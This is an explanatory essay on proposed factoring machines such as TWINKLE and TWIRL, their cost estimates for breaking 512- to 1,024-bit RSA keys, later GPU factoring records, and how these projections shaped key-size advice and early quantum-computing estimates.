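A 512-bit key requires the number field sieve, which leaves even more work for the supporting PCs. In the first of two ways to organise the sieving, the device scans about 900,000 rows of 18 billion candidates each. The PCs can easily supply the starting points fast enough, but they must also finish factoring the promising candidates, which may contain several large primes. This takes about 0.7 seconds per useful result, and up to 100 million results are needed, so one PC would take more than two years. That is 12.5% of the time PCs would need to do all the sieving themselves, so by Amdahl's law no device could gain more than a factor of 8. Lenstra and Shamir estimated a gain of about 8 at 10 GHz, with 44 supporting PCs, and about 7 at 1 GHz. The device would also need about ten wafers instead of one.

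The second way is to sieve only candidates known to be divisible by a chosen larger prime. This cuts the number of candidates by a factor of 17 and makes the final factoring more than six times faster, but it shortens each row to 8,192 candidates. The original TWINKLE would have to reload all its counters after every row, which alone would take almost eight years. Lenstra and Shamir therefore proposed a smaller wafer with about 20,000 cells, loaded only with the primes that would hit the current row. A PC would need 8.8 seconds to find those primes for a batch of rows that the device can finish in 0.6 seconds, so each device needs about 15 PCs, plus one for the final factoring. Together they would sieve a 512-bit number in about half a year. The 16 PCs alone would need a little over a year, so adding the device speeds up the sieving by a factor of 2.3.

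In 1999 Shamir expected TWINKLE to make the number field sieve 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. A year later, he estimated a gain of 2.3 to 8 times at the key size he had singled out.

| Number | Baseline on PCs alone | Device | PCs per device | Gain over those PCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 bits | Quadratic sieve | 10 GHz | 9 | 65 |
| 384 bits | Quadratic sieve | 1 GHz | 1 | 59 |
| 384 bits | Number field sieve | 1 GHz | 1 | 13 |
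| 512 bits | Number field sieve | 10 GHz, long rows | 44 | 8 |
| 512 bits | Number field sieve | 10 GHz, short rows | 16 | 2.3 |
| 768 bits | Number field sieve | 10 GHz, short rows | 16 | 2.3 |

For 768 bits, Lenstra and Shamir scaled up the design with short rows. They estimated that 5,000 devices and 80,000 PCs could finish the sieving in half a year, and that the PCs could then do the matrix step in three months if the work divided as well as they hoped. Without TWINKLE, the sieving would take 90,000 PCs about a year, so the devices would save a little over half of the PC time for sieving.

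Memory was another of their arguments for the device at this size. Without it, each of the 90,000 PCs would need about 5 gigabytes of memory. Hardly any PCs had that much, and their own test machine had 192 megabytes. The PCs supporting the devices wouldn't need large memories, so a big organisation could use its ordinary office computers at night and pay only for the devices, which would come to $25 million at $5,000 each.

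### Eight million dollars or thirteen

*Special-Purpose Hardware for Factoring* (Shamir and Tromer, 2005) drops that argument and gives the supporting PCs 5 gigabytes each as well, without explaining the change. It assumes that all the components had become five times faster since 2000, and estimates the price of a year's sieving for a 768-bit number at about $8 million with TWINKLE and $13 million without, a 1.6-fold gain per dollar. Shamir and Tromer called this a relatively modest improvement and identified the auxiliary computers as the bottleneck.

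Their figures also give a rough breakdown of the cost. If computers are five times faster, 18,000 PCs can replace the original 90,000 for $13 million, or about $720 each. With TWINKLE, the job would need 8,000 supporting PCs, costing about $5.8 million. That leaves a little over $2 million for 500 devices, or close to the $5,000 apiece that Shamir projected in 1999. Even free devices would have cut the bill only from $13 million to $5.8 million, so a large error in the price of the device would have mattered less than a small error in the amount of work left to the PCs.

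The $8 million also leaves out the one-time cost of research and development. TWINKLE would save $5 million on a 768-bit number, so it would pay for itself on a single factorisation only if its design cost less than that. Shamir's 1999 figure for a prototype, hundreds of thousands of dollars, is well below that limit, but the figure for TWINKLE's successor, TWIRL, is $10 million or more.

No one is publicly known to have built a TWINKLE device, so its projected clock rate, power use and $5,000 price remain untested. By the end of 1999 researchers had factored a 512-bit key on ordinary computers, which removed the most obvious reason to build one.

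TWIRL grew out of an idea that Lenstra and Shamir had rejected. After the first TWINKLE paper, other researchers suggested replacing the lights with electronic adders, for instance in a long chain through which every candidate would pass. Lenstra and Shamir thought this less efficient, partly because a single failed adder could break the chain. Shamir and Tromer revived the chain design but widened it so that thousands of candidates could pass through side by side.

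## TWIRL and rival designs for factoring 1024-bit numbers

Shamir and Tromer called their widened chain TWIRL, for The Weizmann Institute Relation Locator. They took its central idea from Daniel Bernstein, who argued in a 2001 grant proposal that people who factor large numbers on ordinary computers pay mostly for idle memory.

### A processor for every piece of memory

The sieving and matrix steps both go through an enormous input many times. On a PC, one processor fetches that input from memory a piece at a time, so almost all of the memory is idle at any moment, although it costs far more than the processor. Bernstein proposed attaching a small processor to each piece of memory and running all the processors at once. He judged machines by price multiplied by running time, the same measure as dollar-days.

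Bernstein designed a circuit for the matrix step, which mainly consists of repeatedly multiplying a huge table of zeros and ones by a column of bits. In *Analysis of Bernstein's Factorization Circuit* (2002), Lenstra, Shamir and colleagues worked out what the circuit would cost for a 1,024-bit number. They assumed a table with 40 million columns and 4 billion ones. A 1 GHz processor that handled one nonzero entry per tick would need 4 seconds for each multiplication. Bernstein's grid would have about 63,000 cells on each side, or roughly one cell per nonzero entry, and each cell would exchange data only with its neighbours. It would finish a multiplication in about 1.5 milliseconds, 2,600 times faster. If a cell cost no more than the memory it replaced, the grid would add nothing to the cost of the hardware.

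At this size each cell would need many more transistors than that. Lenstra and colleagues allowed 2,000 per cell, which meant 273 wafers. To connect the wafers, they suggested cutting each one into a cross and overlapping the arms of neighbouring crosses, which they thought would triple the price to $4.1 million.

| Matrix step for a 1,024-bit number | Price | Time | Dollar-days |
|---|---|---|---|
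| Bernstein's circuit as he described it | $4.1 million | 14 days | 57 million |
| One PC | $4,460 | 4 years | 6.5 million |
| 66 PCs working together | $24,000 | 27 days | 640,000 |
| Redesigned grid on one wafer | $5,000 | 6 hours | 1,300 |

By Bernstein's own measure, his circuit was nine times worse than a single PC and 90 times worse than 66 PCs. Lenstra and colleagues kept the principle but changed the “design”. Bernstein's cells sorted their contents three times for each multiplication, whereas in the redesign each cell sent a message directly towards its destination, which took a twelfth of the time and a third of the silicon. A later group found failures in this routing method. Lenstra and colleagues saved even more by storing the table once, in dense memory, and multiplying it by 208 columns at the same time. Altogether, the redesign was 45,000 times cheaper than the original and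 fitted on one wafer.

These figures depend on a small table, which needs stricter sieving. Lenstra and colleagues estimated that stricter sieving would take about five times as much work. The sieving that takes the least work would produce a larger table, and their grid would then need 391 wafers, costing $2 million, and would run for more than two years.

### Three times as many digits, or 1.17

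Bernstein calculated that, for the same cost, his proposed circuits could factor numbers with 3.01 times as many digits as conventional machines could. This caused alarm because some people took it to mean that common RSA keys were no longer safe.

The factor comes from a formula for how the cost of the number field sieve grows with the number n:

exp(c × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

The constant c depends on the machine and on how one measures cost. Since ln n is proportional to the number of digits in n, and ln ln n hardly changes, two methods cost about the same when c³ times the number of digits is the same for both. Bernstein used c = 2.85 for conventional machines and c = 1.976 for his circuits. By this estimate, his circuits could factor numbers with about three times as many digits for the same cost, since (2.85/1.976)³ is about 3.

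Lenstra and colleagues replied that Bernstein had compared a new machine with an old one that nobody had tuned for his measure, price multiplied by time. The c of 2.85 for conventional machines assumes sieving with a very large memory. Mathematicians had known for years that the elliptic curve method can test candidates for smoothness with hardly any memory. It is slower than sieving in practice, but for large enough numbers its price multiplied by time is lower. Using it reduces c for conventional machines to 2.08 and the gain from Bernstein's circuits from 3.01 to 1.17. If one counts only operations and ignores the price of the machine, his circuits could factor numbers only 0.92 times as long as conventional machines could.

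In *Historical notes on the cost-effectiveness of circuit NFS*, Bernstein agreed that the low-memory methods were old, but argued that the observation that they saved money was new. Silverman's cost analysis and the second TWINKLE paper, both from 2000, had discussed the state of the art without mentioning this saving. Bernstein's claim to credit seems fair, but it doesn't make the factor of 3.01 a good measure of how much safer or weaker keys had become.

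Neither factor is much use for judging 1,024-bit keys, because the formula leaves out terms that become negligible only as numbers grow without limit. At 1,024 bits those terms can outweigh everything else, as the comparison with 66 PCs shows. Bernstein himself wrote in *Cost versus operations* that 1,024-bit keys might turn out to be easy or fairly hard to break, and that only a careful cost analysis could settle it.

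The practical disagreement was over the estimate that sieving would need 30 million PCs. Because of that figure, Lenstra and colleagues concluded that 1,024-bit keys were as secure as many people had believed, however cheap the matrix step became. They conceded that other hardware might perform the same operations for less, and Bernstein's objection to their baseline was soon proved right on paper. TWIRL, designed by two of the four authors who wrote their analysis, first appeared publicly in an informal session at Asiacrypt 2002, the conference that published the analysis.

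### One record for each prime

In *Factoring Large Numbers with the TWIRL Device*, Shamir and Tromer start from a chain of adders, one for each prime. Each candidate's running total moves along the chain by one adder per clock tick, and each adder whose prime divides the candidate adds that prime's logarithm to the total. One candidate leaves the chain per tick, the same rate as in TWINKLE.

TWIRL moves 4,096 totals in parallel lanes, so 4,096 candidates leave on every clock cycle. It keeps a single record for almost every prime and sends the prime's logarithm to whichever lane needs it. Copying each adder and its counter 4,096 times would gain nothing, because the device would grow as fast as its output.

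This works because a prime's next contribution is easy to predict. The prime 1,000,003, for example, divides every 1,000,003rd candidate. Since 1,000,003 is 244 × 4,096 + 579, its next contribution comes 244 ticks later and 579 lanes further across. If that runs past the last lane, the count continues from the first lane one tick later.

The largest primes in this part of the design are near 3.5 billion and contribute only once in about 850,000 ticks. Giving each one its own counter, as TWINKLE did, would repeat the waste that Bernstein had pointed out. TWIRL stores the records for these primes in DRAM, the dense memory used in PCs, divided into 8,490 banks with a small processor for each. The processor reads a record, sends out the prime's logarithm, and calculates when the prime is next due. It then writes the record back to the place in memory that it will read just before that time. The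 processor can therefore read through its memory in order, over and over, and always find the records it needs next without sorting them.

The device handles more than 99.9% of the primes this way. Primes below about 520,000 contribute too often for this method, so they have their own circuits, with several copies spread across the lanes. The device can tolerate losing an occasional contribution because it only has to pick out promising candidates for a later check.

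The number field sieve uses two smoothness tests. The second involves many more primes than the first, so Shamir and Tromer run them one after the other. Only about one candidate in 5,000 passes the first test, so the second device can scan 32,768 candidates per tick while keeping totals for at most 32 of them. Eight first-stage devices feed each second-stage device.

TWIRL also avoids the bottleneck that made TWINKLE uneconomical, because it updates the starting points on the wafer instead of on PCs. Ordinary computers would still have to factor the medium-sized numbers left over from promising candidates. In *Factoring estimates for a 1024-bit RSA modulus*, Lenstra, Tromer and colleagues expected 77 billion of these factorisations, at 30 milliseconds each. That would take 74 PCs a year, a negligible part of the cost.

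### From 33.4 seconds to $10 million

The candidates for a 1,024-bit number lie in 2.7 × 10^8 rows, called sieve lines, with 1.1 × 10^15 candidates in each. A cluster of eight first-stage devices and one second-stage device, running at 1 GHz and processing 32,768 candidates per tick, finishes a line in 33.4 seconds and would need about 286 years for all of them.

A third of that work is unnecessary. Each candidate is a pair of whole numbers, and a pair with a common factor only duplicates the result of a smaller pair. Skipping the pairs in which 2 or 3 divides both numbers cuts the time to 194 years by Shamir and Tromer's figures (the rounded inputs give 191), so 194 clusters could finish in one year.

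Each cluster takes up three wafers, two for the first-stage devices and one for the second-stage device. At $5,000 a wafer, the 582 wafers cost $2.9 million. A common rule of thumb is to double the price of the silicon to cover packaging, power supplies, cooling and the PCs that collect the results, but Shamir and Tromer tripled it to be careful. That gives $8.7 million, which they rounded up to $10 million. Design, simulation and masks would add a one-time cost of about $20 million, so the first machine would cost about $30 million, not including a year's electricity.

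Multiplying by three protects against only some kinds of error. If the clock ran at half the planned speed, the buyer would need twice as many clusters, and the margin would cover most of the extra cost. An error in the size of the circuits could do more harm. The second-stage device covers 65,900 square millimetres, as much as 500 Pentium 4 chips of the time. That is 93% of the area of a 30-centimetre disc, and slightly more than the 63,600 square millimetres that Lenstra and colleagues had allowed for a wafer a year earlier. If the circuits were a tenth larger than planned, the device wouldn't fit on one wafer. The designers would then have to leave out some of the primes or split the device between wafers. By 2005 Shamir and Tromer were warning that splitting it would make it much slower.

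The area was also one of the less certain inputs. Shamir and Tromer estimated it from assumed transistor counts, such as 96,400 for each memory bank's processor and its share of the surrounding circuits. They hadn't tried to arrange so many units of different sizes on a wafer, which they said was not a trivial task. They wrote of the whole estimate: "We have not done any detailed VLSI design, let alone actual implementation." (VLSI, very-large-scale integration, is the engineering of chips with huge numbers of transistors.) They asked readers to treat the figures only as order-of-magnitude indications.

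### The draft that would have found too few smooth numbers

The first estimate's limit on which primes count as small was weaker than its hardware design. A sieving machine has to store too many primes if this limit is too high, and smooth candidates become too rare for the search to finish if it is too low. In their draft of February 2003, Shamir and Tromer set the limit at 250 million by extrapolating from the 512-bit factorisation of 1999, and they put the cost at $10 million for one year.

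Lenstra, Shamir, Tromer and four colleagues tested that choice. They constructed polynomials for an actual 1,024-bit number, calculated how often the polynomials' values would be smooth, and compared the results with tests on more than 100 billion real values. The calculated frequencies were slightly too high.

The draft's limit would give far too few suitable results. A factorisation would need about 29 million, and the best of Lenstra and colleagues' five polynomials would give about 150 that were completely smooth. Sieving programs also use results that are smooth apart from one or two larger primes, but even with a generous allowance for these, the total stayed below 250,000. The draft also described a simpler version, priced at $50 million, that used only completely smooth results. Lenstra and colleagues calculated that it would cost about 13,000 times as much.

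The extrapolation went wrong because the 512-bit factorisation had used a low limit, partly to fit the memory of the PCs used. This added little work at 512 bits, but scaling the same choice up to 1,024 bits put the limit in a range where the work rises steeply as the limit falls. For one polynomial, counting only completely smooth results, the best limit was about 2^47. Lowering it to 2^39 multiplied the work by 10, and lowering it to 2^34 multiplied it by about 4,500. At 2^28, close to the draft's limit, the work was more than a quadrillion times the minimum.

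Shamir and Tromer then raised the limit to 3.5 billion for the first test and 26 billion for the second, 14 and 104 times the draft's value. They also found a better polynomial. The price stayed at about $10 million only because they had made the device more efficient, mainly by running the second test only on candidates that had passed the first. The estimate was therefore less stable than the unchanged price might suggest, since two large changes had happened to cancel.

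The corrected settings should produce 19 billion usable results, about half the number that would certainly be enough. Past factorisations had always needed fewer than that number, but nobody could predict how many fewer at 1,024 bits. If 19 billion proved too few, the owner could recover by running the same machine for longer. Searching twice as many candidates would yield about 50% more results.

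The check also moved Lenstra a little towards Bernstein's position. Higher limits mean more primes to store, so the cost of memory matters more. He and his colleagues wrote that a carefully designed machine based on the elliptic curve method might eventually overtake TWIRL, though not necessarily at 1,024 bits.

### Avoiding wafer-sized circuits

Most of the engineering objections to TWIRL were about its size. Batina and colleagues saw no clear way to make such large chips. TWIRL's designers had raised similar doubts about other people's machines. In slides for a talk, *Hardware-Based Implementations of Factoring Algorithms*, Shamir, Tromer and colleagues questioned the feasibility of both Bernstein's 273 connected wafers and a sieving device that needed several wafers. Connecting wafers is easier in TWIRL, since each first-stage device sends only 12 bits per tick to the next wafer.

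In 2002, Willi Geiselmann and Rainer Steinwandt designed a sieving device based on Bernstein's grid. Each cell of their mesh keeps the total for one candidate, and the primes are distributed among the cells. When a prime divides a candidate, a message carrying the prime's logarithm travels from cell to cell until it reaches that candidate's total. Shamir and Tromer estimated that a wafer full of TWIRL devices would sieve a 512-bit number 1,600 times faster than a wafer of this mesh. The mesh uses about 2,500 transistors to store each prime, while TWIRL uses 90 bits of DRAM. Duplicate entries also fill three quarters of the mesh.

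Geiselmann and Steinwandt published an improved mesh in 2004, which also kept large primes in dense memory. For 768-bit numbers, it needed 6.3 times as much silicon as TWIRL for the same speed, but it used smaller, separate chips. Shamir and Tromer estimated that restricting TWIRL to chips of similar size would roughly halve the gap, which means TWIRL would need about twice as much silicon for the same speed.

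Jens Franke, Thorsten Kleinjung and four colleagues proposed SHARK in 2005 as a direct response to doubts about very large chips. It consists of many small chips joined by a network and would cost about $160 million, 16 times TWIRL's price. Both estimates exclude electricity. SHARK relies heavily on factoring the numbers left over after sieving and has millions of dedicated units for this, whereas TWIRL leaves it to a few dozen PCs.

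In 2007 Geiselmann and Steinwandt published a new design for 1,024-bit numbers that also used chips of moderate size. It needed about 2.5 to 3 times as much silicon as TWIRL. If that estimate is right, avoiding wafer-sized circuits accounts for a factor of only about 3, so most of SHARK's extra cost came from its other design choices and more cautious pricing. The size of TWIRL's circuits was therefore a serious objection to building that particular machine, but it did little to make 1,024-bit keys safe.

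### From $5 trillion to $1.1 million

Shamir and colleagues collected earlier estimates for the same job, a year's sieving for one 1,024-bit number. With SHARK and the later figures included, the largest estimate is more than four million times the smallest.

| Design | Equipment | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PCs, 2000 estimate | 100 million PCs with 170 gigabytes of memory each | $5 trillion |
| PCs, 2005 lower bound | 57 million PCs with at least 10 gigabytes each | over $100 billion |
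| TWINKLE | 3.5 million devices and 14 million PCs | about $100 billion |
| First mesh design | Millions of devices, several wafers each | $10–100 billion |
| SHARK | Many small chips joined by a network | about $200 million |
| TWIRL, 130 nanometres | 582 wafers | $10 million |
| TWIRL, 90 nanometres | Fewer wafers, more primes on each | $1.1 million |

The figures for PCs alone differ by a factor of more than 40. The $5 trillion estimate works out at $50,000 per PC because of the enormous memory required. In 2005, Shamir and Tromer deliberately underestimated the cost of using PCs, allowing only a billionth of a second for each addition and $2,000 for each PC. TWIRL is 500,000 times cheaper than PCs by the first estimate and about 11,000 times cheaper by the second, with no change to TWIRL itself. Even with the smaller advantage, TWIRL would still be cheaper than PCs if its own estimated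 cost were far too low.

The lowest figure in the table assumes a move from the 130-nanometre manufacturing process to the next one, at 90 nanometres. Lenstra and colleagues expected this to halve the area of the circuits and double their speed, which would cut the estimate from $10 million to $2.5 million. The rest of the saving came from fitting more primes on the wafer. At 130 nanometres, the second-stage device had no room for as many as its designers wanted. With more primes, the machine could find enough smooth candidates with less searching.

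Someone who wanted to break only one key would lose most of the ninefold saving. Shamir and Tromer still expected a one-time cost of $10 million to $20 million at 90 nanometres, so the first machine would cost $11 million to $21 million, compared with about $30 million before. The one-time cost also discouraged smaller trials. A TWIRL device for 512-bit numbers would need only about 800 square millimetres of silicon, roughly the area of six Pentium 4 chips, and could finish the sieving in 6 hours. It would have tested the timing, the memory banks and the delivery of logarithms between lanes without requiring a wafer-sized circuit, but nobody is publicly known to have built one.

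## What happened to the factoring projections after 2003

By the end of November 2026, no one had publicly factored a 1,024-bit RSA key, with TWIRL or otherwise. The public record was 896 bits. All the records since 2003 were set on hardware that anyone can buy or rent. Researchers used ordinary processors until 2020 and then switched to GPUs (graphics processing units), which contain thousands of small processors and are now bought mainly for AI.

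### From 768 to 896 bits

| Number | Bits | Factored | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 | about 900 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 | early 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 4,900 GPU-days (13 GPU-years) |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

A core-year is one processor core running for a year. Cook warns in *New RSA number factored* that the names of RSA numbers are confusing, because some give the number's length in decimal digits and others give it in bits.

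Scientific American's *record 232 digit number from cryptography challenge factored* gives the figure for RSA-768, which refers to a 2.2 GHz core. Ten years later, a French and American team factored a number 27 bits longer with less than half as many core-years. Their cores had almost the same clock rate, but newer processors do more per clock cycle and the software had improved. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that the same team's 829-bit factorisation ran on tens of thousands of machines over a few months. Schneier's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) gives 2,450 core-years for the sieving and 250 for the matrix, so even an infinitely fast sieving device would have reduced the total work only about elevenfold.

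Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, announced the next record by posting a 130-digit number and the words "divides RSA-260" (Scientific American, *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). Anyone could check the claim with a single division. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* lists 643 GPU-days for choosing the polynomials, 3,813 for sieving and 467 for the matrix, worth about $414,000 at market prices. Lu still used the number field sieve, but with help from AI coding agents he had adapted the open-source program behind the 2020 record to run on GPUs. He estimated that this made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known result.

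Sixteen days later Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with help from the company's AI model Claude. *CUDA-MPQS* (Januszewski and Heinrichs, 2026) reports that he used up to 2,048 GPUs over ten days.

The running-time formula for the number field sieve gives a rough estimate of the cost of factoring a 1,024-bit key. With c = 1.92, the usual constant when counting only operations, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. That would be 900 GPU-years, or about $28 million at the price per GPU-day that Lu used. The true figure could be a few times lower, because GPU costs between 512 and 862 bits have grown more slowly than the formula predicts. It could also be higher, because a much larger matrix is hard to spread over many GPUs. The $28 million estimate is close to the $30 million that Shamir and Tromer projected in 2003 for their first 1,024-bit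 machine.

Some attacks on 1,024-bit keys now avoid factoring. The Russian news report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) says Google DeepMind's AI agents found a way to forge signatures with less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key. It works only if the attacker controls at least about half of the signed block. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports another attack that cuts the work at 1,024 bits from 2^80 operations to 2^65. That attack applies only to RSA without the usual padding, and the attacker must first get the key's owner to process billions of numbers the attacker has chosen.

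### TWIRL's claims at 512 and 768 bits

Shamir and Tromer also made claims about smaller numbers, of sizes that ordinary hardware has since factored many times. For 512 bits, they projected that a $10,000 wafer full of the small six-hour TWIRL chips could finish the sieving in under ten minutes.

Public factorisations have been much slower. In *Factoring as a Service* (2015), Valenta, Heninger and colleagues showed that a non-expert could factor a 512-bit key in under four hours for $75 on rented Amazon computers. In July 2026 Januszewski and Heinrichs sieved a 512-bit number in 10.8 hours on 64 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and the whole factorisation took 29 GPU-days. They used the quadratic sieve, which they acknowledge is the wrong method at this size, to test whether every stage could run on GPUs. They cite Lu, who factored a number of the same length with the number field sieve in about 1.2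 GPU-days.

At that rate, matching the ten-minute run projected in 2003 for a $10,000 device would take about 173 GPUs of 2026, assuming the work divided perfectly among them. If that projection was as optimistic as Wiener's 1997 estimate for DES, which was off by a factor of 39, the device would still match about four GPUs.

The advantage is much smaller at 768 bits, where Shamir and Tromer expected one $5,000 wafer to finish the sieving in 95 days. Interpolating between Lu's figures for 512 and 862 bits gives an estimate of 300 to 700 GPU-days, depending on the method. Three to seven GPUs could therefore match the wafer, and a 39-fold error would make the wafer much slower than a single GPU.

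A fairer test uses the computers researchers had when they factored RSA-768 in 2009. Doing 2,000 core-years of work in 95 days takes about 7,700 cores. Sieving alone would take somewhat fewer, because the 2,000 core-years include the matrix and other steps. The 7,700 cores would have matched the wafer's cost only if each had cost 65 cents.

But TWIRL's one-time cost at this size was $10 million to $20 million. With that included, ordinary cores are cheaper if each costs less than $1,300 to $2,600, and a server core in 2009 probably cost a few hundred dollars. Ordinary computers were therefore the better purchase for factoring one 768-bit number, even if TWIRL would have worked exactly as projected. An attacker who wanted to factor dozens of such keys every few months would have spent far less with TWIRL, since each extra wafer cost only $5,000.

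The same calculation is even less favourable at 512 bits. If the small device cost $10 million to design, its owner would have to factor more than 130,000 keys to save money compared with renting computers at $75 a key.

### Factoring machines that people built

Factoring machines are older than electronic computers. *Special-Purpose Cryptanalytic Devices* describes Eugène Carissan's 1919 device, which had 14 concentric brass rings, as the first known sieving machine that worked. D. N. Lehmer and D. H. Lehmer built several more in the 1920s and 1930s, using bicycle chains, gears with photoelectric detectors, and film. These machines searched for perfect squares rather than smooth numbers, and general-purpose computers did not yet exist as an alternative.

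In 1982 and 1983 Jeffrey Smith and Samuel Wagstaff built the Georgia Cracker, a highly parallel computer that worked on 128-bit numbers. It used the continued fraction method, which the quadratic sieve was already beginning to replace. Smith then worked on Quasimodo, a quadratic sieve machine that never ran properly. General-purpose computers overtook it, and it was eventually dismantled.

Engineers built only parts or small versions of the modern designs. In 2004, Sashisu Bajracharya and three colleagues put a mesh for the matrix step on FPGAs. It followed Geiselmann and Steinwandt's version of the redesigned grid, which splits the circuit into smaller chips. The prototype helped show that such a mesh could be built, but only analysis on paper revealed the failures in its routing method.

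CAIRN 2, the FPGA machine that spent 30 days sieving a 423-bit number, is the only modern device known to have done the sieving for a whole factorisation. *Integer Factoring Records* credits a Fujitsu group with the first use of specialised hardware to factor a number with the number field sieve. That number had 128 digits, and this appears to be the same run. The two accounts differ on whether it used the general method or an easier one for numbers of a special form. The number was smaller than the 512-bit one that people had factored on ordinary computers eight years earlier.

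### What unbuilt machines did to key lengths

TWIRL influenced security advice before anyone had checked its numbers. In May 2003, Burt Kaliski of RSA Laboratories responded to the design with *TWIRL and RSA Key Size*, which recommended 1,024-bit keys only for data that needed protection until 2010, and 2,048-bit keys for data that needed it until 2030. The estimate circulating at the time came from the flawed February draft, but the corrected design cost about the same, so the advice didn't need to change.

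NIST, the US standards agency, stopped approving new signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys after 2013. The public factoring record was then 768 bits and stayed there until 2019. Nadia Heninger, who helped set the 2019 and 2020 records, said that regular records are needed to update key-size recommendations. But a record shows only what researchers with borrowed computers have done, so anyone estimating what a rich attacker might do had to extrapolate from the records or rely on designs like TWIRL.

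*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) went further and estimated what a government could afford. The paper was about Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which two computers use to agree on a secret key over an open line. An attacker can break it with another form of the number field sieve, which also has a sieving step and a matrix step. Many servers used the same few primes, so an attacker could do the slow part of the computation once for each prime and then break individual connections with little extra work. By the paper's estimate, breaking the most common 1,024-bit prime would let an eavesdropper read connections to 18% of the million most popular HTTPS websites.

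Adrian and colleagues estimated that one such prime would take about 45 million core-years on ordinary processors. Even at $100 a core, finishing in a year would cost $4.5 billion. They instead assumed special-purpose hardware, based on published designs, and put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. The US budget for code-breaking and related work was $10.5 billion in 2012, so either sum was affordable, but only the lower one made an attack look like routine spending. Their conclusion that a state could plausibly do this therefore depended partly on machines that nobody had publicly built.

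It was still reasonable to use the projections this way. Under the number field sieve formula, adding 150 bits to a 1,024-bit key multiplies the work of factoring it by about 39, and moving to 2,048 bits multiplies the work by about a billion. TWIRL's cost estimate could therefore have been wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction without changing the case for 2,048-bit keys. The longer keys still had an enormous margin if the estimate was too high, and people had replaced their keys a few years early if it was too low. A company deciding whether to pay for a TWIRL machine would have needed a far more accurate figure.

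### Why no one has shown a working machine

Perhaps TWIRL would not have worked. The wafer-sized version might have been impossible to manufacture, as Batina and colleagues suspected, but that doesn't explain why nobody built the designs that used smaller chips. A less visible risk is an error that appears only at full size. Januszewski and Heinrichs found one in their GPU program, which stored each candidate's running total of logarithms in a single byte, with a maximum value of 255. At 140 digits the totals stayed just below 250, and the program worked. At 155 digits they reached about 277 and wrapped round to small values, so the program discarded an estimated 98% or more of its completely smooth candidates. Januszewski and Heinrichs fixed this in software. On a finished ASIC, the same mistake could have meant paying for new masks, and a successful 140-digit prototype would not have revealed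 it.

The one-time cost explains why no public machine was built, even if the design was sound. University teams had access to research clusters, but no research grant was likely to cover $20 million for a chip that could only factor numbers. Prize money could not cover it either, since RSA's largest prize was $200,000, and the company later ended the challenge, saying that the industry no longer needed it. GPU makers, in contrast, spread their design costs over an enormous market, so people who factor numbers got much of the benefit of special hardware without paying to design it. An H100 has 16,896 small cores, which is close to what Bernstein described in 2005 when he warned that ordinary computers might become meshes of processors.

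The move to longer keys eventually removed the remaining commercial reason to build a machine for factoring 1,024-bit keys. In 2003 such a machine would have threatened a large share of the internet's keys, and it would still have had plenty of targets in 2010, but most of them were gone a few years later. It would have been no use against the longer keys that replaced them, since by Cook's estimate a 2,048-bit key would take roughly 10 billion times as much work as RSA-260. The move is therefore a good explanation for why nobody started building TWIRL after about 2013, but it does little to explain why nobody did in the first several years after 2003.

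These reasons all apply less strongly to an intelligence agency, which could have used one machine on many keys and would have had no reason to announce it. Tromer's web page *The TWIRL integer factorization device* describes the design as hypothetical and notes that the cost per key would fall significantly for an attacker who factored several numbers at once. Adrian and colleagues argued that leaked documents about the US National Security Agency's attacks on private networks were consistent with the agency having broken a 1,024-bit prime. The documents are weak evidence of this, because the agency could have obtained keys in other ways, and they don't show which hardware it might have used.

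Rumours are even weaker evidence. In November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) traces much of the discussion to a blog comment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said he didn't know whether the rumour was reliable and later crossed the comment out. Germany's cybersecurity agency opened a review of claims that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026), but no company had claimed to have done it. Kommersant's *Маск прокомментировал данные о взломе алгоритма шифрования RSA-2048 с помощью ИИ* also found no confirmed evidence of a break. Anyone who had broken it could prove it as Lu did, by publishing a single factor.

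## Estimates for a quantum computer that factors RSA keys

Most projections for breaking a 2,048-bit key concern quantum computers, because classical machines are nowhere near factoring a number that large. A large quantum computer would be programmable, so it isn't strictly special-purpose hardware. But nobody has built one, and engineers project its size and speed from a design and a set of assumed components, much as Shamir and Tromer did for TWIRL.

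The projections rely on an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the number 77. When successive powers of 18 are divided by 77, the remainders are 18, 16, 57 and so on, first reaching 1 at the 30th power. The 15th power, halfway to the 30th, leaves a remainder of 43. The numbers on either side of 43 are 42, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and 44, which shares the factor 11.

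For a 2,048-bit number, an ordinary computer has no practical way to find when the remainders start to repeat. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, so it can compute the remainders for a combination of many exponents at once. The quantum Fourier transform then makes it likely that a measurement will reveal the repeat length. Computing the remainders takes nearly all the computing resources. An ordinary computer can do this for one exponent in under a second, but a quantum computer has to do it with very unreliable parts.

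### Why one reliable qubit takes many noisy ones

A physical qubit is an actual device, such as a small superconducting circuit or a single atom. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) assume that one in every 1,000 operations on physical qubits goes wrong. The factoring calculation needs billions of operations, so the machine has to correct errors as it runs.

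Their method, the surface code, spreads one reliable "logical" qubit over a square patch of physical ones. Some of these hold the data, and others repeatedly check neighbouring data qubits for errors without revealing the data. The size of the patch is its code distance, d. Gidney and Ekerå allow 2(d + 1)² physical qubits per patch and assume that each increase of 2 in d makes errors ten times rarer. At d = 27, a logical qubit takes 1,568 physical qubits and fails about once in 10^15 rounds of checks.

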